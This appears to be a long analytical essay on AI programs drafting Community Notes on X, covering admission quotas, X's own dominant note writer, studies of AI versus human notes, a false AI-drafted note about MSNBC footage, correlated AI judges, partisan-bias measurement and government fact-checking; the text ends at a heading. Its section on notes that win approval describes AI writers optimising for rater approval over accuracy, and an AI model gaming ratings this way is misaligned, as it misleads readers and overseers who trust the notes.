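Volunteers write notes too slowly and on too few posts to keep up with X. In July 2025 X announced that programs could draft notes, but only people would rate them. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, explained the restriction in TheWrap's *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes*, saying that AI models are good at searching through a lot of material but they "make mistakes, they hallucinate things, they can be biased".

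Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, made the case for this division of labour. They argue that people trust community notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them. If human raters with different viewpoints still decide what appears, the system keeps its legitimacy and gains speed. Several of the paper's authors, including Coleman, worked on Community Notes at X, so it is partly a defence of their own design. It is nevertheless frank about four risks:

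- Programs may learn to write notes that persuade raters but are wrong.
- Human writers may lose interest.
- Notes may converge on one bland, inoffensive style.
- Raters may face more drafts than they can read.

### How a program earns the right to draft

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can register a program to write notes, using an X account that is not already a contributor's. According to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, the program first writes practice notes that no rater sees, and X runs three automatic checks on the latest 50. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must be free of harassment and abuse. The third check uses a model trained on past ratings to predict whether raters would find the notes helpful, and none of the three establishes whether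 a note is true.

Once admitted, a program gets a daily quota that depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes displayed − notes rejected) / notes submitted

X bases a program's daily quota of notes on its hit rate, leaving some little-seen notes out of the calculation. If X displays 18 of a program's 100 notes and raters reject 3, its hit rate is 15 percent (18 minus 3, out of 100) and it may submit up to 200 notes a day. A rate of 10 percent allows 50, and a rate of 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of a program's last ten decided notes, its quota falls to two notes a day.

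Programs can write notes only about posts on lists that X gives them. Users have questioned these posts, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok something like "is this true?". The shortest list has about 428 posts a day, each of which several users have asked X to annotate. The longest has about 24,389, and a single question to Grok can be enough to put a post on it. Programs start with the shortest list and need a good record to see the others. Users therefore have some influence over which posts get examined, but X decides how much each request or question counts.

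By the summer of 2026, 65 accounts had begun this process, 32 had submitted notes for rating and 19 were still active.

### The largest writer belongs to X

AI programs wrote about 11 percent of the notes displayed in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January, according to Indicator. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent. Indicator described this as power passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

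Much of the note writing had passed to X. Miller and colleagues report that between 2 and 29 June a single program, X's Community Writer, produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those displayed. The program operates through several accounts. In October, DiResta reported that X ran the six AI note writers that dominated the system. Outsiders may have owned some of the eight accounts in May, but X's program probably wrote most of the notes from those eight.

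The Community Notes team, now part of SpaceXAI, built and runs the Community Writer. Its code is in xAI's public repository, and two versions of Grok draft its notes. One is the general model Grok 4.20, and the other was trained further on past notes and ratings. Musk's companies therefore own the platform, the chatbot that answers questions about posts, the formula that decides which notes appear and the program that writes most of them.

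The team says the Community Writer gets no private data and must follow the same admission rules and quotas as everyone else's programs. That removes the most obvious unfair advantage. But the team writes those rules and can change them when they become inconvenient for its own program.

People still write notes. X displayed 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, and in June 30 percent of the posts with a displayed note had attracted no AI drafts. But volunteers' motivation is a concern. Indicator reported in October 2025 that the number of people writing notes each month was already falling. It also described research which found that new contributors whose first note narrowly passed the display threshold were 5 percent more likely to write another than those whose first note narrowly failed. If AI drafts take up raters' time, fewer volunteers will get that encouragement.

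### Do the machines write better notes?

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X displayed 13.07 percent of the AI notes and 18.02 percent of the human ones. However, the AI notes usually arrived later, because the program had to wait until enough users had questioned a post. They received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and the bridging formula penalises notes with few ratings.

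Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings, using X's scale from 0 to 1. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. In a smaller comparison of people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes again scored higher on helpfulness, at 0.21 against 0.18. This is good evidence that a carefully built program can match human writers, but weaker evidence that its notes appeal equally to left and right.

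*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers every AI writer from September 2025 to March 2026. Its results look much better for AI. X displayed 18.0 percent of 31,464 AI notes but 8.9 percent of 392,451 human notes. Each displayed AI note took 304 ratings, including ratings of AI notes that failed, while each displayed human note took 908.

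The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Purnell compared AI notes on posts that users had already questioned with human notes on any post. In Li and Bakker's study, the human notes were on the same posts as the AI notes, and they appeared about twice as often as human notes in general. Much of the AI advantage in Purnell's figures may therefore come from the choice of posts.

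When raters marked a note unhelpful, they called it argumentative or biased in 21.2 percent of cases if AI wrote it and 33.3 percent if a person did. They called it incorrect about equally often, in 31.9 percent of cases for AI notes and 31.6 percent for human ones. The most common complaint about AI notes, at 50.6 percent, was that the post didn't need a note. AI notes seem to have a better tone than human ones, but AI doesn't seem to be better than people at choosing which posts need a note.

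X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, experienced contributors have been able to ask Grok for a draft. Others rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok then decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts.

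The suggestions helped, since later versions scored higher on average than first drafts. But Grok adopted 37.7 percent of suggestions criticising a source and only 1.2 percent of those expressing a value judgment. That may be sensible editing, but it means Grok determines the final wording, with contributors only advising on it.

Only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes were displayed, against 14.1 percent of notes that AI wrote alone and 9.0 percent of notes that people wrote alone. The main problem seems to be a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version of it, and most people who rated a first version did not rate the second. But three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other kind of note, so the feature may still be useful where nobody else is writing.

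None of the three studies checked whether the notes were true. They measured what raters thought of them.

### The MSNBC note

An AI program wrote the draft note that wrongly dated MSNBC's protest footage to 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified the author as Zesty Walnut Grackle, an account X had labelled as an AI contributor. A month later, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that the account had written 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than twice as many as anyone else. Raters had approved 174 of them.

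*Anatomy of a Narrative Virus* (Guinn, 2025) reconstructs the sequence. MSNBC showed the crowd in Boston at about 11:35 on the morning of 18 October. At 2:18 that afternoon, an X user posted a screenshot of what appears to be a private answer from Grok, saying that the footage came from a march in January 2017, although the trees in the video had leaves. Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed its first note at 4:23. Over the next 25 hours it proposed similar notes on 12 more posts before writing one that accepted the footage as genuine.

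BBC Verify, quoted by The Alaska Current (2025), concluded that Grok had apparently taken its false claim from the unapproved note, whose three links did not support the claim. Guinn's timeline suggests that Grok made the mistake first. Both could be right if Grok's private answer started the rumour and the note then gave Grok something to cite in public.

Guinn also suspects that Zesty Walnut Grackle was itself built on Grok, partly because its notes changed as Grok's answers did. This is a guess, and CJR did not name the operator. The Community Writer's published code lists the accounts the team has used, so readers can check whether Zesty Walnut Grackle was one of them.

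None of the 13 false notes appeared under a post, but contributors can see drafts. Some contributors with large political followings posted screenshots of the note as evidence against MSNBC, even though the draft was marked "Not shown on X" in the screenshot that Lead Stories examined. The program repeated a mistake that a careless volunteer might have made once or twice, and each of its 13 drafts gave someone another chance to take a screenshot.

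Guinn would expel contributors who share unapproved notes, but this would be hard to enforce and would also punish people who share a draft to criticise it. It would be better to block unsupported drafts before they reach raters. The Community Writer now compares images of a post with images of the sources its note cites. If the note says a video is old, a source must contain the same video. A working check of this kind would have blocked all 13 notes.

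### What raters still control

Raters can stop a bad note from appearing, and they do use this power. CJR found an AI draft claiming that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, apparently unaware of his second term, and raters kept it off the site. But they can only judge the notes that reach them. In June the longest list gave the Community Writer 682,889 posts, and most of the selection happened before any person saw a note:

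| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Selected by a model that predicts whether a note would pass | 116,649 |
| Program drafted a note | 76,787 |
| Program submitted a note for rating | 8,981 |
| X displayed the note | 946 |

The selection model saves raters from wasting time on hopeless drafts, but it also removes posts that deserve a note. Before this step, the list included 73.4 percent of the posts that eventually received a human-written note. Afterwards, it included 55.8 percent, so the model had discarded about a quarter of the listed posts that volunteers went on to annotate successfully.

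Human approval protects better against false flags than against missed ones. If the program classifies a post as not worth a note, or drafts one and discards it, raters have nothing to approve. Volunteers can still write their own, but they first have to notice that a note is missing.

Because so many notes go unrated, the Community Writer also tries to conserve raters' attention by withdrawing notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This uses ratings efficiently, since the program used 22 percent of all ratings to produce 52 percent of displayed notes. But it also lets a few early raters get an AI note withdrawn before most people have seen it, which a coordinated group might exploit.

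The same shortage would limit any attempt to annotate AI answers in this way. Raters cast about 33.6 million ratings on the notes in Purnell's study. If all of those ratings had gone to AI notes, at 304 ratings per approved note, only about 110,000 notes would have been approved in seven months. That could cover many recurring claims, but only a small fraction of the different answers that chatbots give.

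### Notes that win approval

The Community Writer is built to maximise the number of notes that raters find helpful. Past ratings shape which posts it selects, how one of its models writes and which drafts it discards. Programs with a good record can see how the ratings on their notes divide between the two ends and the middle of the viewpoint scale.

Usually this should make the notes better, because raters like good sources and neutral language. But raters can also prefer a false note to an accurate one. Suppose a post says that a new drug halves the risk of a stroke, and the trial did find this overall. One possible note says "the trial found a smaller effect" and links to a long scientific paper. Another explains that the drug halved the risk only for patients over 70, and that the evidence for younger patients is mixed. The first note is false, but it might get better ratings because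 it is short and sounds confident, and few raters will read the paper.

Training on ratings could also steer programs away from claims that are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a post was harder to check, raters were slightly more likely to say that the note missed key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect. A program trained on those ratings might choose easy targets, such as an old photograph, over a misleading claim about pensions.

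The best test would be for experts to check a random sample of displayed AI notes without knowing who wrote them. If the notes became more popular over time but no more accurate, Li and colleagues' first fear would be coming true.

### When Grok checks Grok

Several AI systems can agree and still be wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI models act as judges and measured how far their mistakes coincided. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula shows how much independent evidence that leaves:

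effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. The overlap was even greater among the most accurate models, including those from different companies, so using a rival company's AI as a second checker helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an AI judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Judges especially overrated weaker models from their own provider or family.

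The Community Writer uses Grok to draft notes and customised Grok models to help filter them. If it considers a public reply in which Grok is confidently wrong, it will most likely draft no note. Human raters judge notes independently, but they cannot rate a note that was never drafted. They may also have consulted Grok. Wack and Warren found that Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note, and that the median displayed note arrived 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post. By the time raters see a note, many people may already have read Grok's answer.

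### Can open code keep X honest?

X's best answer to these worries is that outsiders can inspect the system. SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code, its prompts and the training code for the models that select posts and withdraw notes. Purnell, and De and colleagues, used the public data to do their studies without asking X's permission. Anyone can also build a competing program. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes one that focuses on American politics, uses Anthropic's Claude models and searches for existing fact-checks before writing.

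This openness makes some kinds of interference risky. If someone added an instruction to the published prompt to ignore posts by Musk, outsiders could find it. They could also compare how often the Community Writer and independent programs propose notes on the Musk posts available to both.

But publishing the prompt does not explain why a model behaves as it does. If SpaceXAI retrained Grok and it became more lenient towards certain sources, the notes would change even if the published code stayed the same. Disclosure can also come late. In May the public data showed that a few AI accounts had become dominant, but Indicator still took their owners for hobbyists and researchers.

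The largest gap concerns notes that the program drafts but does not submit. In June it drafted notes on about 68,000 posts from the longest list and submitted none of them for rating. Some drafts were surely bad, and publishing them immediately would invite more screenshots like those of the MSNBC note. Mahadevan's site already lists recent posts that its program chose not to annotate, with counts of the reasons. SpaceXAI could do the same after a few weeks' delay. Outsiders could then check whether the Community Writer withholds notes more often when they would embarrass Musk, Grok or a politician Musk supports.

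## Telling partisan capture from unequal accuracy

Flagging one party more often doesn't show that annotators are biased, because that party may have made more misleading statements. Yet the most common accusation against annotators infers bias from such counts, which may well be accurate. People already count the notes and warnings that readers can see by party, and if SpaceXAI published the notes that its program withholds, somebody would soon count those too.

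### Why counting flags cannot settle it

Suppose an annotator examines 1,000 AI answers that support Party A's claims, of which 100 are misleading, and 1,000 that support Party B's, of which 50 are misleading. The annotator catches 80 percent of the misleading answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the accurate ones, whichever party they support. It therefore flags 98 answers that support Party A and 59 that support Party B. Answers supporting Party A are flagged two thirds more often, although the annotator treated both parties alike.

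Suppose the annotator is harsher on Party B and wrongly flags 6 percent of the accurate answers that support it. The totals become 98 and 97, which look fair, yet an accurate answer is three times as likely to be flagged if it supports Party B. If the annotator instead favours Party B by catching only 40 percent of the misleading answers that support it, the totals are 98 and 39, and nobody could detect the bias from those two numbers alone.

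| | Group A | Group B, same standard | Group B, more false flags | Group B, more missed flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers flagged | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Accurate answers flagged | 18 | 19 | 57 | 19 |
| Total flags | 98 | 59 | 97 | 39 |

The share of flags that are mistaken isn't a reliable test for bias either. When the annotator applies the same standard to both parties, 32 percent of the flags in group B are false, against 18 percent in group A, because group B contains fewer misleading answers. Party B's supporters could publish a list of 19 real mistakes and still be wrong to conclude that the annotator is biased.

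Two other figures do reveal it. The false flag rate is the share of accurate answers that the annotator flags, and the missed flag rate is the share of misleading answers that it doesn't flag. Calculating either rate requires someone other than the annotator to decide which answers are misleading.

### Who gets flagged on social media

American conservatives have long said that social media companies punish them for their politics. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* that tested this claim on Twitter. Mosleh and four colleagues sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the American election in October 2020, half with the hashtag #Trump2020 and half with #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of those who used the Trump hashtag and 4.5 percent of those who used the Biden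 hashtag. Suspension is far harsher than annotation, but the accusation of political bias takes the same form in both cases.

The researchers then compared what the two groups had shared. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, from mainstream papers to fake news. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that they also collected ratings from a politically balanced panel of 970 ordinary Americans, since conservatives often distrust fact-checkers. The median user of the Trump hashtag had shared four times as many links to sites the panel rated low-quality as the median user of the Biden hashtag. Trump supporters still shared far more such links when only the panel's Republicans set the ratings.

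Using only Republicans' ratings is a good answer to the complaint that the judges are biased, because it lets supporters of the party that made the complaint set the standard. The balanced panel also doesn't seem to have marked sites down just for being conservative, since it rated the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* relatively highly, as well as *The New York Times*.

But the study rated whole sites rather than individual claims, so sharing an accurate story from a low-rated site counted against the user. People may also distrust a site because they have never heard of it. Reason points out that nobody outside Twitter knows exactly why it suspended each account. Conservatives could also have both shared more misinformation and been treated more harshly for the same offence. The results show only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias, and Mosleh accepts that they do not rule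 it out.

The timing may matter too, since the losing candidate in 2020 said the election had been stolen. The magazine *Reason* suspects that Democrats shared more dubious excuses after losing in 2016. However, the researchers found a similar pattern in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* also found this pattern among American politicians. The share of Republicans' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9 percent in 2016–2018 to 11.3 percent in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1 percent. Those figures use a list of sites compiled independently of NewsGuard, whose ratings the paper's main analysis used.

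Community Notes allows a test of particular posts without professional judges. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes that contributors proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed, and used an AI model to read the poster's posts when two methods disagreed.

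Contributors wrote 60 percent of their proposed notes on Republicans' posts. Of the 19,569 notes that the bridging formula approved, 70 percent were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats'. The formula approved 10.41 percent of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts and 6.78 percent of those on Democrats'. Joe Biden's posts drew 1,011 proposed notes, of which 13 were approved. The gap between the parties was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 82 percent of the posts with approved notes, and narrowest on the economy, where they wrote 64 percent.

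Renault and colleagues considered two alternative explanations for the gap, and their data counted against both. The first was that Republicans post more, but Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394 containing the word "the". The second was that most contributors are Democrats who target their opponents. In that case, bridging should have made the imbalance smaller among approved notes than among proposed ones, but it was larger.

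I find the second argument stronger than the first.

Contributors mostly write notes on posts with large audiences, so the right comparison would be with widely read political posts, which are rare in a random sample. The growing imbalance makes simple partisan voting an unlikely explanation. But it could also arise if left-leaning contributors wrote better-sourced notes, or if Republicans' misleading posts were easier to disprove. Every approved note could then be fair even though more of the Democrats' misleading posts went without one, as in the last column of the table.

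These studies cover what Americans posted, so they don't show how often AI answers that favour each party are misleading. AI answers are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can put the same questions to every chatbot but can't make two politicians post about the same subject. Several organisations tested chatbots this way in 2026, but their results are hard to reconcile.

### Similar chatbots, very different error rates

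For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January on 10 false claims then in the news. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the three kinds of prompt it uses. The innocent prompt asks whether the claim is true, the leading prompt assumes that it is, and the malign prompt asks for help spreading it. If each chatbot received all three prompts for every claim, there would be 330 answers, and the 28.79 percent failure rate that NewsGuard has quoted would mean 95 failures. The malign prompts test whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, which matters, but they are weak evidence of how often it misleads someone who wants the truth.

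In their July test, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, once neutrally and once as if the story were true. They left out the malign prompts. An answer passed only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI repeated the story and cautioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so NPR did not count the answer as a pass.

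The chatbots passed about three quarters of the time, so their failure rate was not far below the one in NewsGuard's own audit. NPR still called the result surprisingly good, partly because the chatbots were less likely than traditional search results to leave a false story entirely unchallenged. The two headlines differed in large part because the organisations chose different comparisons.

Full Fact's work alone gives two very different impressions of chatbots. In one project, Full Fact (2026) asked them about fakes and false claims circulating online, before and after it published its fact-checks, and found 39 major errors in five months. Grok said that an AI-generated video of a small boat crossing the English Channel was real. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission after Full Fact had debunked it. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact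 had tested older models through the developer interface.

The other project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, asked leading chatbots 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support every day for ten weeks. Staff scored the answers by hand. Many were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehood behind the sensitive questions, although some were out of date or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. The first project looked for errors among new fakes, where they were most likely, while the second asked about things citizens need to know.

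Forum AI, a startup co-founded by Meta's former head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, reports in *Introducing NewsBench* that 90 percent of AI answers about the American midterm elections were flawed. That figure combines factual errors, political slant and poor sources. About 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Even a stock price that was off by a few dollars counted as an error.

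The AI judges that scored Forum AI's 12,542 answers agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86 percent of the time. That is decent agreement, but the 14 percent disagreement rate is higher than the error rate the judges found for ChatGPT. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, tested chatbots on practical voting questions in June. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) report in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* that 29 percent of answers in English were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Only 6 percent were strictly inaccurate, while 16 percent were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. When separate questions included false claims about elections, no chatbot endorsed the claim more than 4 percent of the time.

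These differences in method can reverse the ranking of chatbots. The table compares the 2026 results with the scores NewsGuard published for named chatbots in August 2025. The Decoder and beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reported those earlier scores.

| | NewsGuard, August 2025: repeated a false claim | Forum AI, 2026: any factual error | de la Fuente and colleagues, 2026: voting answer not accurate and complete |
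|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini | 17% | 25% | 16% |
| Claude | 10% | 41% | 36% |

Of these three chatbots, Claude came first in NewsGuard's audit and last in the other two, while ChatGPT came last in NewsGuard's and first in the others. The companies had released new models in the meantime, which may explain part of this. NewsGuard's scores are also consistent with a test of just 30 prompts per chatbot, in which case a single answer could move a score by more than three points. A chatbot can also be good at spotting hoaxes but careless with dates and figures. Accuracy depends on the form of the question as well. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that the best chatbots answered over 90 percent of multiple-choice questions about that day's news correctly, but did 11 to 13 percent worse when they had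 to answer freely. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that accuracy also fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong.

An annotator faces the same choices as these auditors. Whether it flags only hoaxes or every wrong detail may change which chatbot it flags more, even if it favours neither company. Similarly, if one party's supporters spread more invented stories and the other's misuse more statistics, the annotator's definition of "misleading" will largely determine which party gets more flags.

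In a September audit, NewsGuard analysts checked chatbot answers for citations of partisan websites that resemble local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that left-leaning sites of this kind appeared in 36.3 percent of 168 answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. An annotator that labelled every such site would have labelled left-leaning ones about three times as often, and those counts could easily start an argument about bias. But the progressive networks had also published much more during the period, so the gap need not reflect a preference by the chatbots or the annotator.

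### Who defines a neutral answer?

Measuring political slant is harder still, because the auditor has to decide what counts as a neutral answer. *The Washington Post* reported that GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 80 percent of its answers to political questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the test. The *Post* had told the chatbots to answer in at most 30 words. Without that limit, the share fell to 62 percent, and without the rest of the *Post*'s instructions it fell to 34 percent.

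The post's next step was to drop questions on which few people in one party held the view the *Post* had assigned to it, such as whether America should conquer territory for resources. That left 15.8 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same changes reduced the share from the *Post*'s 43.3 percent to zero.

But mentioning both sides is a low standard, since a chatbot can describe two arguments and always prefer the same one. The author had AI judges look for any such preference, and they found that 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions leaned left to some degree. The data could therefore support calling the same answers 16 percent biased or 73 percent biased.

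Issues & Insights (2026) describes a test that used factual questions to avoid this problem. Each of its 100 questions was meant to draw out a falsehood popular on the left or the right, and every chatbot except Grok repeated more falsehoods from the left than from the right. One question asked what portion of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. All the chatbots correctly answered that it is less than 1 percent. But a question about families who struggled to afford food at some point in the year would have a much higher answer, and people on the other side might get it wrong. The choice of questions in such a test can therefore be challenged even when the answers are beyond dispute.

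### Four checks an outsider could run

The easiest check is to swap the parties. An outsider writes pairs of claims that differ only in the party, such as "the Republican governor cut school spending by 8 percent" and the same sentence about a Democrat. The outsider then supplies matching invented evidence for both claims and sees whether the annotator treats them alike. If the annotator is a program, it could go through thousands of pairs in an afternoon. This test would expose an annotator that reacts to party names.

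A test that uses invented pairs of claims would not expose an annotator that avoids one party's claims altogether, because the tester chooses which claims the annotator examines. Invented pairs also leave out the disputes that matter most, since few real claims about abortion or immigration have an exact mirror image. A failed test can also have causes other than partisanship. Forum AI gave chatbots the prompts "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with both, which suggests sycophancy more than partisan bias. Grok took the right-wing position both times.

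For real cases, a panel with equal numbers of reviewers from each party can judge answers without knowing which ones the annotator flagged. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study covering 15 countries, used another useful safeguard. One group of experts wrote the reference descriptions and a different group scored the chatbots, so nobody was defending their own text.

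A panel should publish each party's verdicts separately, because an average can hide a complete split. If Republican reviewers think the annotator wrongly flagged 6 percent of accurate answers and Democrats think it was 2 percent, the panel should report both figures. When the two parties agree, the finding is much harder to dismiss. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes research in which Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers. Their agreement is good evidence of how the answers come across, but an answer that sounds slanted can still be accurate, and a panel can't detect a mistake that both parties share.

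Neither check will find many missed flags unless the annotator also publishes cases it examined and didn't flag. Reviewers need a random sample of these, because the annotator could leave out embarrassing cases if it chose them itself. The sample also has to be large. In the fair version of the example, 20 of the 902 unflagged answers in group A are misleading, as are 10 of the 941 in group B. A sample of 100 from each group would contain about two misleading answers from A and one from B, too few to compare. It would help to mix answers already known to be misleading into those the annotator examines, as long as it couldn't recognise them. For private chats, the annotator could publish its decisions on test questions instead of users' conversations. None of this covers answers the annotator never examined.

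With those cases available, outsiders can calculate false and missed flag rates for each party. Of the four checks, only this one would expose both kinds of bias in the example. By a standard statistical calculation, they would need about 380 accurate answers from each side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between false flag rates of 2 and 6 percent. NewsGuard's 10 claims per audit would be far too few. The rates also depend on who judges which answers are accurate, so it would be wise to calculate them with each party's verdicts in turn, as Mosleh and colleagues did with Republicans' ratings.

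Unequal rates would establish bias, but not capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the annotator's decisions must also have shifted towards an interest that deliberately caused the shift. To look for a shift, an outsider could save a fixed set of answers and submit them to the annotator every few months. NewsGuard warns that repeating an audit of chatbots can give different results because the chatbots change, but a saved answer stays the same. If the annotator began flagging more of Party B's accurate answers and no new evidence had emerged about them, the cause would probably be a change in the annotator. It might have switched to a new AI model or acquired a funder close to Party A, and only its contracts, messages and staff could show which was responsible.

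## Governments as annotators and as a source of pressure

Governments have more ways to influence annotators than any private funder does, because they write laws, open investigations and sign large contracts. A government can run its own fact-checking office, pressure independent checkers, or set terms that AI companies must meet. Courts have found it easier to stop an official fact-checker than to deal with pressure that officials apply in private.

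### When the state does the checking

Officials are often the best source on a question. An election office knows when the polls close, and a chatbot that links to its website gives voters the information they need. Problems arise when officials judge what other people say about the government.

In April 2023, India's government amended its rules for online platforms so that an official fact-check unit could identify posts about "any business of the Central Government" as fake, false or misleading. A platform that kept hosting such a post could lose safe harbour, its legal protection from liability for what users write.

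The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and other media groups challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. The government answered that the unit would check only facts, not opinion or satire, and that the courts would have the final say. It also said that platforms could add a disclaimer to a flagged post instead of deleting it, which would have made the scheme close to annotation.

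The two judges who heard the case disagreed in January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck the rule down, partly because it made the government the judge of claims about itself. He didn't think the disclaimer was realistic, because no platform would risk its legal protection for one user's post. Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld the rule. In March the government named the fact-check unit of its Press Information Bureau as the official checker, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later.

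A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel in September 2024, and the court struck the rule down. Chandurkar found the words "fake or false or misleading" too vague without a definition, and expected them to have a chilling effect on platforms. He saw no good reason to police claims online that newspapers could freely print. India's constitution also lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech, which include public order and defamation but not falsehood.

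The ruling left the unit open but took away its legal force. The Press Information Bureau had published fact-checks since 2019 and continued to do so, including during India's conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. Platforms and readers can ignore these checks, so the checks do much less harm than the rule would have. Officials also kept other ways to get posts removed. In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, a government portal for sending removal notices to platforms.

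The effects of a rule like India's would be harder to notice if it applied to chatbots. When a platform deletes a post, the author usually finds out and can complain. An AI company could avoid trouble by having its model repeat the official verdict, and users would not know that the answer had changed.

A Singaporean law comes closer to pure annotation. Since 2019, ministers have been able to order people and platforms to leave a statement online but attach a correction notice with a link to the government's version of the facts. Readers can compare the two versions and see who wrote the correction. But the minister decides what is false, and anyone who disagrees can go to court only after asking the same minister to reconsider.

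The best argument for official annotators is that voters can remove a government but not NewsGuard or X. This argument is weaker for notes about the government's own record than for notes about, say, the safety of a toy, because voters need independent information to judge that record, and an official annotator can influence that information.

### Fact-checking in the service of a regime

*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) reviews research on how authoritarian governments use fact-checking to their advantage. Russia's state-backed War on Fakes project endorses claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses others as manipulation. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network.

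Some of these checks are partly accurate. Fact-checkers associated with Iran's government pointed to AI-altered protest photographs as evidence that the protests were staged. A note saying that such a photograph was altered would be true, but the conclusion the checkers draw from it is deceptive, and so is their choice of which photographs to examine.

Authoritarian governments also use crowds. During the pandemic, a Russian state-sponsored project called Coronafake asked people to collect news reports that contradicted official accounts, including death counts. Another, Lapsha.Media, lets users share their analysis of supposed fakes. Asmolov says it is hard to know how many people take part, but the projects show that using volunteers does not make an annotator independent if the state decides what counts as false. Community Notes at least requires agreement between people who usually disagree,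 but honest agreement would be hard to get in a country where one side risks prison for speaking.

AI may make this kind of control easier. Journalists have found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor questions about the war in Ukraine, while the Chinese model DeepSeek avoids sensitive questions about Chinese politics. Russian models also censor topics sensitive to China, and Chinese models restrict discussion of Russian politics. A Russian user who checked a Russian model's answer about either government against a Chinese model's might therefore find the same omissions in both and take the agreement as confirmation.

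The head of TASS has said that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not as proof that the system works. If it does work, TASS, which NewsGuard scored at 15 out of 100, could help produce its own annotations, and NewsGuard and TASS would each advise readers to distrust the other.

Asmolov proposes that AI systems set out competing interpretations and their assumptions instead of ruling on what is true. This would suit disputes about the causes of a war. It is riskier for disputes about whether an army bombed a hospital, because the government responsible may be content for readers to conclude only that accounts differ. Asmolov says that accepting ambivalence does not make all claims equally valid, but someone would still have to decide which claims to include.

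### American officials and the platforms

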